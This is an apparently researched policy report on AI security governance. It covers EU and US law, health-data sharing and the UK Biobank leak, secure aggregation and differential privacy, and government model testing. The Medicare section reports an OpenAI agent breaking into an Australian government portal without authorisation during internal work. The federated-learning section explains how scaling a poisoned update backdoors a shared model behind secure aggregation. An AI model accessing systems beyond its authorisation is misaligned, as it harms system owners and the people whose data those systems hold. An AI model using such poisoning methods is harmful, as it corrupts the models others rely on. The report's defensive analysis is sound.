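These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

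Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must report serious incidents, adequately protect these models and their physical infrastructure, and test the models, including with adversarial attacks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories should also have independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

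Having millions of users does not by itself make a chatbot like Grok high-risk, so Articles 12, 15, 43 and 72 would probably not have applied to its altered prompt in May 2025, even if they had been in force. Article 55 could apply to the underlying model, but its security duty concerns the model and its infrastructure and does not mention system prompts.

### US laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. The law does not require an independent audit, and companies can redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security.

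Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that found and removed a backdoor before anyone was hurt might have nothing to report in that category.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous ones.

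- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If a regulator approved an AI system before release, later changes would go unexamined unless the regulator also set conditions for updates. Evaluators inside a company would be better able to see those updates, if they had access to the deployment records as well as the model.

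### Whether audits reduce incidents

No published evidence shows that audits or certificates reduce tampering with AI systems. Measuring the effect would be difficult. If 5% of developers had a known incident each year and audits halved that rate, a study would need about 900 audited developers and 900 unaudited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. There are far fewer leading developers than that, and many incidents never become public. Audited companies might also report more incidents at first because their monitoring had improved.

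Evidence from other fields is encouraging but indirect. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations may be more likely to adopt the controls, so certification may not explain the whole difference. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers chose the factories at random. But it tested a reform of existing audits. Inspectors could also check those audits by measuring the pollution again, whereas an auditor who misses a backdoor in an AI system may never learn of the mistake.

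## Sharing data between public bodies and companies

An auditor can follow records through one company's systems, but the records that AI developers want often belong to other organisations. Suppose a company wants to train a model that predicts which patients will need emergency care, and three hospitals hold the records. The simplest arrangement is for the hospitals to remove names and addresses and send the company copies, but this creates risks for both sides.

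| Risk | Who bears it | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Patients and hospitals | An employee of the company posts or sells the file |
| Reuse beyond the agreement | Patients and hospitals | The company trains a second product on the same copy |
| A model that reveals its data | Patients, hospitals and the company | A user gets the finished model to repeat part of a record |
| Altered records | The company and its model's future patients | Someone changes diagnoses before the company trains on them |
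| A stolen or altered model | The company | Training runs on a hospital's computers, and someone there copies or changes the weights |

A signed snapshot of the records would help only against changes made after the hospitals signed it. It would not prevent disclosure, because a leaked copy is identical to the original.

Removing names gives limited protection. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, sent the code-sharing site GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 about data that researchers had posted there, according to The Next Web. One file listed hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. If about 100 of them went into hospital on any given day, the expected number admitted on two particular dates by chance is 400,000 × (100/400,000)², or 0.025. Anyone who knew the dates of a neighbour's two unrelated operations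 could probably find the neighbour's row and read the rest of it.

Keeping the file secret may not be enough if the company releases a model trained on it. *When AI forgets to forget* (2026), a summary of MIT research by the law firm CMS, reports that some large models trained on de-identified health records may memorise parts of them and reveal sensitive details when prompted.

### Bringing the analysts to the data

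In a secure research environment, the records stay where they are and the analysts' code comes to them. OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying the records of family doctors (GPs) in England, works like this:

1. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data.
2. The platform runs the code on the real records automatically, without giving the researchers direct access to them.
3. Researchers look at the results inside the environment through a tool called Airlock, which, as Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) explains, restricts very large files and certain file types.
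4. If they want to take a table or graph out, two reviewers normally check it independently.
5. A public log records all activity that uses real patient data and links to the code.

Reviewers are needed because tables that look harmless separately can reveal private information about a person when combined. If one table shows 41 patients with HIV at a clinic and another shows 40 after leaving out the clinic's only patient over 90, a reader can work out that this patient has HIV.

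By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and produced over 100 published outputs, according to OpenSAFELY. OpenSAFELY's *Platform news* gives a better idea of how well the safeguards work than these figures, which measure only use. In December 2025 the platform began showing users only the last 10 kilobytes of each program's log, because code could accidentally print a few rows of patient-level information during debugging. Keeping such data hidden from analysts therefore depended partly on their own code. OpenSAFELY considers the risk minimal, since the rows would carry pseudonyms and only approved users could see them.

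The platform accepted only Covid-19 studies until February 2026, when it opened to other research, as Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced.

Output checking works well for tables, which a person can read, but badly for a trained model, which may be many gigabytes of numbers with fragments of records somewhere inside. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, argues that developers should test such models inside the environment and leave with only what they have learned. This would protect patients but leave the company in the example without a model to sell. The hospitals could instead keep the model inside and let approved users query it there, but they would have to pay for the computing and watch for queries designed to extract records.

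### UK Biobank's missing check

UK Biobank began letting approved researchers download de-identified records in 2012, under a contract that required them to delete the data when their project ended. It introduced a secure platform in 2020, and in 2024 made it the only way for most researchers to access the data. Researchers were not supposed to download participants' records from the platform, but they could download their results, and nobody screened those files.

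On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the charity UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found that, of more than 160 listings, three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000 people. The charity traced the three to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researchers said that someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank could not independently verify these explanations. It believes that nobody bought the data, although a firm it had hired did obtain one set of participant-level records linked to a listing.

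The recipients were hospitals, not AI developers, but a company with the same access could have exported records the same way. UK Biobank already knew that the platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep GP records off the platform until those checks were in place.

UK Biobank closed the platform and says a repeat "should no longer be possible" once checks are in place. That is too optimistic, because it believes the people involved modified the records before exporting them, and someone willing to do that could also try to disguise records as results. Checks make this harder, especially for large files, but reviewers can miss disguised records.

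Reopening has been slow. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) planned a phased return from September, with no downloads at first, then manual checks, and automated checks by early 2027. On 22 October he wrote that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, but that official approval was still outstanding, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages.

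### Foresight and the Covid-only records

A secure environment can stop records from leaving and still host a project that the records' owners never agreed to. Foresight is a generative model that predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that they used Llama 2, a model from Meta. Because anyone can download Llama 2, the researchers could train it inside NHS England's secure environment without sending records to Meta.

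The dispute was about NHS England training the model on GP data collected for a different purpose, Covid-19 research. The doctors' union and the Royal College of GPs said they had not known about this. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that they asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

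Outsiders have been able to verify little since then. In a complaint to the ICO, medConfidential (2025) said the public register of data uses had one relevant line, from 2020, which did not describe a project that began in 2023. In response to a request, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). In 2026 medConfidential wrote that the investigation report did not seem to be public.

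medConfidential also says the researchers had not asked for any results to be checked for release before the pause, and it questions the basis for their public claims of success. The group strongly opposes the project, so its account needs corroboration. NHS England could easily settle whether the researchers had asked for checks by publishing the environment's record of release requests.

A new government direction in 2026 allowed wider use of the GP records, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. That direction does not show that the project had permission in 2025.

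### Training without pooling the records

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model while each keeps its own records. The company sends the current model to the three hospitals. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own patients' records and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The company's server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) applies this approach to models of the same general kind as Foresight.

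An update can reveal records. If a hospital trained on a single patient, for instance, its update would depend on that patient alone. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates by adding random masks that cancel out in the total. Suppose three hospitals' updates for one weight are 4, 7 and 10. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The first and second hospitals choose 3, the first and third 4, and the second and third 1.

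| Hospital | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | +3 + 4 | 11 |
| Second | 7 | −3 + 1 | 5 |
| Third | 10 | −4 − 1 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server receives 11, 5 and 5 and can compute only the total, 21. Real systems choose masks from a huge range and let the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each number sent looks random.

If the third hospital loses its connection, the other two numbers add up to 16 instead of 11, because two of the masks no longer cancel. In the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and others published in 2017, participants hold pieces of one another's secrets, so a large enough group can reconstruct the missing masks. With 1,024 participants and about a million numbers in each update, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as an unprotected system.

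### Poisoned updates behind the masks

The same secrecy protects an attacker. If an intruder changes the third hospital's update from 10 to 100, the server gets a total of 111. That total may look odd, but the server cannot identify which hospital caused the change. If the other updates vary widely, the total may not look odd at all.

Averaging dilutes a poisoned update, but an attacker can compensate by enlarging it. If the server averages 100 updates, multiplying the poisoned one by 100 cancels the dilution. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and others, 2018) reports that an attacker chosen for a single round could immediately make the shared model perform a backdoor task with 100% accuracy.

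The company can't screen the training examples, because they never leave the hospitals. Each hospital would have to run the filters itself, and a dishonest one could skip them. Testing the combined model after each round will catch crude damage but probably not a backdoor.

One remedy is to make each participant prove that its update obeys a rule, such as a limit on its size, without revealing the update. EIFFeL, a system that Roy Chowdhury and others published in 2022, does this. With 100 participants, a tenth of them malicious, it trained a classifier of handwritten digits to the same accuracy as training without poisoned updates, and each round took 2.4 seconds. The classifier was tiny compared with a language model, so each round would take much longer for a large model. An attacker can also send many poisoned updates that each stay within the limit.

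Another option is to mask updates only within small groups. With 100 hospitals in ten groups of ten, the server would see ten totals and could ignore any that differed sharply from the rest. But each hospital's update would be hidden among ten instead of 100, and rejecting one group's total would discard the updates of up to nine honest hospitals. Five attackers in different groups would corrupt half the totals, leaving no honest majority.

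### Limiting what a result reveals about one person

Even a correct total can give something away. If the first two hospitals share their updates with each other, they can subtract 4 and 7 from 21 and learn that the third hospital's was 10. Differential privacy, which can limit the influence of a poisoned example, also limits how much any result can reveal about one person, whatever else the reader knows. A procedure M satisfies the full definition if

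Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results. The correction term δ allows for rare exceptions and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, is a simple example. A hospital asks patients whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Each patient privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if they have used drugs and 1/4 if they have not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3, ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0.

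If a share p of the patients have used drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

q = 1/4 + p/2

so the hospital can estimate p as 2q − 1/2. If 3,500 out of 10,000 patients say "yes", the estimate is 20%. Any one "yes" remains weak evidence, raising the probability that the patient has used drugs from 20% to about 43%.

This makes the estimate less accurate. Its standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.40 if everyone answered truthfully, so the hospital would need almost six times as many patients to get the same accuracy.

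An organisation that held the true answers could produce a much more accurate count by adding noise only to the total. With the same ε, the noise would typically change the count by one or two patients, compared with almost 90 under randomised response. But patients would have to trust that organisation with their answers. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If patients answered the same question ten times with fresh coin tosses, the limit on the ratio would rise from 3 to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

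Training a model requires many noisy steps, so the loss of usefulness can be large. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google judged that models trained this way were about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. A hospital would want it to cover a patient's whole file, which may span many sequences, and that would require more noise or more patients.

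Public bodies are still deciding how much protection they need. After the breach at UK Biobank, its oversight committee found a lack of hard evidence about the risk of re-identification. It recommended joint research on that risk and on remedies such as differential privacy, and said the research should take future AI models into account.

### Computing together inside secure hardware

Hospitals and a company can also train a model together on a server with a trusted execution environment. They first agree on the training program. The hospitals encrypt their records, and the company encrypts the model's weights. They release their keys only after the hardware attests that it has loaded the agreed program. The program then decrypts the records and weights in protected memory, trains the model and releases only what the agreement allows.

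A protected environment can ease the conflict between preserving privacy and detecting poisoning. In federated training, a program inside it could examine each hospital's update, reject suspicious ones and give the company only the total. The program would still miss well-disguised poison, but masks would no longer hide the individual updates from it.

The partners have to review the program as well as trust the hardware. The hardware protects the agreed program as it runs, even if that program leaks records by writing out a model that has memorised them. The partners could reduce this risk by adding differential privacy to the training, though this would lower accuracy, as described above.

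### Contracts, logs and deletion

A data-sharing agreement has to specify what the company may use the records for, because no technical method can settle that. It also has to specify which records are covered, who may use them, and the date by which the company must delete them. It should also specify whether a model trained on the records counts as part of the data, who may receive that model, and whether the hospitals can send an auditor.

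UK public bodies often organise data-sharing rules under the "Five Safes": safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. The Office for National Statistics first developed the framework, which is central to the government's July 2026 guidance on genetic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), according to Progress Educational Trust (2026). UK Biobank said its access rules also followed the Five Safes, although it had no check on outputs. The framework is a useful checklist, but somebody still has to verify that each condition is met.

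The public description of an arrangement can also be wrong. A group led by the US software company Palantir supplies NHS England's Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by different parts of the health service. The initial three-year contract began in March 2024, and the government has to decide by December 2026 whether to extend it (Powell, 2026, *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). In July 2026 NHS England admitted that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). Patients who relied on the documents would have been misled about who could see their records, though the admission does not show that Palantir misused the data or trained a model on it.

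Comparing access logs with the agreement can help people correct such errors. In the UK Biobank case, however, a log would have recorded sessions on borrowed accounts under the registered researchers' names. The charity has obtained its platform provider's logs back to mid-2024, but warns that they may be incomplete. Requiring researchers to log in with a physical security key would make accounts harder to share. An alert for unusually large exports might have exposed the misuse before the listings appeared.

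Deletion is the hardest promise to check, because an auditor can confirm that a company has emptied a folder but not that nobody kept another copy. UK Biobank's contracts had required deletion for years before its oversight committee recommended auditing a sample of finished projects. UK Biobank now also refuses access to institutions that have not met their deletion duties. If the agreement also covers models trained on the records, the company may have to retire its model or retrain it without those records.

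## Sharing models and security information with governments

When a government wants to examine a developer's unreleased model, the developer has more to lose than the government because its weights and trade secrets are at stake. This differs from training a model on hospital records, where the hospitals have the most to lose from a leak. The government also takes a risk when it tests the model, since its questions can reveal what it knows about weapons or which attacks it fears.

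### Four kinds of access

Testers learn more as a developer gives them deeper access, but the possible leaks change too.

| Access | What testers can examine | What the developer risks | What the government risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The service as customers get it, safeguards included | Early news of the model's abilities | The developer can read every question |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A thief with a tester's login could use the unprotected model | The developer can read questions that are likely to be more sensitive |
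| Supervised work at the developer's site | Weights, internal activity and training records | Testers may take away trade secrets in their heads or notes | The developer's machines can record the testers' methods |
| A copy of the weights | Almost anything, including the effects of further training | Someone could steal the weights from a government computer | Little, if the questions stay on government machines |

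Suppose testers ask 300 questions about attacking computer networks, and the public version of a model refuses 99% of them. The three answers they get reveal almost nothing about the model's skill. If a version without refusals answers all 300 and gets 180 right, the testers can estimate its accuracy at 60%, with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. They still need the public version to measure how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

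Neither kind of query is much use for finding a well-hidden backdoor. To run a tool such as Microsoft's scanner, testers must work at the developer's site or hold a copy of the weights. A government that takes a copy must guard it as well as the developer would, and RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet stop the most capable states from stealing weights.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

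A developer may keep training a model after testing ends and release a version the testers never saw. To show that the released version is the one tested, the developer can give testers a hash of the weights they are testing and publish a signed hash at release. Testers who can only send queries have to trust the developer for both hashes. Testers with a copy of the weights can compute the first hash themselves, but they still need evidence of which weights the public service is running. An attestation that covers the weights would provide that evidence.

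Reducing the safeguards complicates the comparison. If the safeguards are separate filters, the developer can switch them off without changing the hash of the weights, as with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the developer trained the model to refuse, removing the refusals changes the weights and produces a completely different hash. The testers then need a signed provenance record showing that both versions came from the same parent. They can also compare the two versions' scores on harmless tasks, though similar scores would support the record without proving it.

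A government with a copy of a closed model's weights could check whether the public endpoint is serving the same model, which ordinary customers can't do. It could buy answers from the endpoint and, with the provider's cooperation, replay them on its own copy using Token-DiFR. This check would also reveal changes made after release, which a single test before release cannot do.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

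In the US, a small unit of the Commerce Department tests advanced models. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

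Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified environments. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that it could measure abilities relevant to national security. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

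NIST also lists an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a pre-release test of a model, done jointly with the centre's British counterpart.

The May announcement says the agreements support voluntary improvements to products, but gives no example of a flaw that testers found or a developer fixed. The centre has since stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader in November. One director lost the job within days of his April appointment, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

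The rules for testing are secret too. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, which Stanciuc (2026) describes as covering their hacking abilities in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The White House did not disclose the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the whole framework prevents outsiders from judging what a successful test means.

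Britain's AI Security Institute depends partly on the US government for early access to American models. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may therefore give the institute early access again, but the reversal does not oblige them to.

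### Commercial models on government networks

Governments use commercial models as well as testing them. An agency that handles secret documents might run one on a network with no outside connection. The developer then can't see how staff use the model, and can't correct it or switch it off remotely.

If a government agency runs a model on a network with no outside connection, someone has to carry each update across, and the agency has to check the signature and run its own tests before installing it. If the agency does this every three months, a fix released at a random time will wait about six weeks on average, plus the time for testing. Letting the developer update the model remotely would deliver fixes sooner, but an attacker with a stolen developer account could use the same route to deliver a malicious change. The agency could allow remote delivery and still require one of its own officials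 to approve installation.

If the developer encrypts the weights to prevent theft, the developer and the agency have to agree on who holds the key. A developer that keeps the key can restrict its release to hardware running approved software, but can also withhold it during a dispute. An agency that holds the key can keep using the model whatever the developer does, but a dishonest official could copy the weights. Splitting the key would prevent either side from decrypting the weights alone. It would also let either side stop the model from starting, which may be unacceptable for emergency work.

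An agency can compare the hashes of the model files it receives with the developer's signed manifest. If the developer has made a separate edition for government, a match shows only that the agency has that edition. Published test results for the commercial model may not apply to it, especially if the government edition refuses fewer requests or has a different system prompt.

The developer also has trouble checking how the agency uses the model. It might have approved the model for summarising documents with certain filters in place, and would not know if officials removed the filters and used the model for surveillance. Hardware attestation could confirm that the filters are in place, but an agency is unlikely to send regular reports out of a classified network. An inspector with security clearance could check the filters on site if the contract allowed it.

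### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

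| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
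| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing records of billions of training and evaluation runs. In its email, the company said it had no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. That statement is consistent with the agent having retrieved non-public data, and it is based on OpenAI's own review. The company offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence.

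By 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had publicly complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admits that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

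The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles was more positive, saying the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections".

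Services Australia has been slow to report its own breaches. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the agency reported 117 of 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email after documenting the Medicare incident. The agency's record suggests that a deadline would be useful for public bodies too, though it doesn't excuse OpenAI's delay.

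Nobody has said that an intruder altered OpenAI's agent, so the breach was not tampering with an AI system in the sense used here. The agent could have behaved in a way OpenAI had not authorised even if it was exactly the version the company meant to run. The case also shows a danger in the testing agreements. A model with reduced safeguards can do harm during the test, so testers need to limit which outside systems it can reach.

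### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November the government announced that it would require AI companies to report breaches and would create a regulator (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). PM&C had recommended only that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

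The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. A rule requiring notice within three days of documenting an incident would have brought OpenAI's email forward by at least 26 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company may not have known what its agent had done. Such a rule might also give companies a reason not to look for incidents, because an undiscovered incident has no deadline. The law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor their agents, including during training and internal tests.

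The law should also name a recipient. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for the public, and the news took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. A single national contact, available at all hours, could have alerted both Services Australia and the officials responsible for coordinating the response.

### Exchanging information about threats

Governments and companies can also warn one another about attacks that have not yet harmed them. PM&C argues that developers have the clearest view of their models' abilities and emerging risks. Its recommendations include exchanging more information with developers, collaborating with them on technical work, and placing government staff inside their companies.

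Suppose one developer finds 300 poisoned documents in a dataset it bought. It could send the documents' hashes to a sharing centre, which would pass them to other developers without naming the source. Each recipient could search its own training data for the hashes without telling anyone what that data contains. An attacker could defeat the search by changing one character in every document, so the centre might also have to share the text or the supplier's name. Sharing the text could help others copy the attack, and naming an innocent supplier could ruin its business.

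Reports about weaknesses need similar care. If an agency's portal has an unfixed flaw, a detailed warning to hundreds of organisations may reach someone who will exploit it. The portal's owner should get the details first, and others after the repair. Investigators need the model's exact version, the agent's instructions and the logs of its actions, which a developer may regard as trade secrets.

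Companies also have legal reasons not to report promptly. A report could become evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution, and a competitor or journalist might obtain it through a request for government documents. Australian officials are considering a new offence that would apply when a model causes harm that its developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. This would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but might also make them more guarded about what they tell the government.

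One compromise would be to keep the company's report confidential and prevent prosecutors from using it against the company, but let them use logs and testimony they obtain in other ways. Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could escape punishment just by reporting the damage. PM&C likewise wants cooperation to come with accountability.

### The case for and against deeper access

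The strongest reason for giving governments more access is that outsiders otherwise depend on a developer's own account of its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should have verifiable evidence, not just faith in institutions, before accepting AI's high-stakes outputs. The Medicare case supports this, since Australian officials knew nothing of the breach until OpenAI told them. But testing the model before release might not have helped, because an internal agent misbehaved during the company's own work. Officials would have needed access to records of that work, or the developer would have needed to check them sooner.

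Developers fear leaks more as the number of copies of a model's weights grows. If five governments each held a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 4.9%. For most tests, supervised work at the developer's site is better, because it gives testers access to the weights without creating another copy. A copy is easier to justify when the test questions are classified.

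A government might also misuse the models and information it receives. A model with its safeguards removed to test its hacking ability would be useful to an intelligence agency that wanted to hack someone. Agreements can restrict who uses the model and for what, but a developer can't easily verify compliance in a classified environment. Keeping the testers separate from agencies that would use the model in operations would reduce the risk.

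Political control of the testers is a related worry. In October the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics in the story feared that officials might alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

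The centre could deposit the hash of each finished report with a body outside the president's control, such as an office of Congress. This would guard against later changes to the findings without publishing anything secret. The hash would not reveal whether someone had pressed the testers to soften the report before they signed it, and it could not force the White House to release the report.
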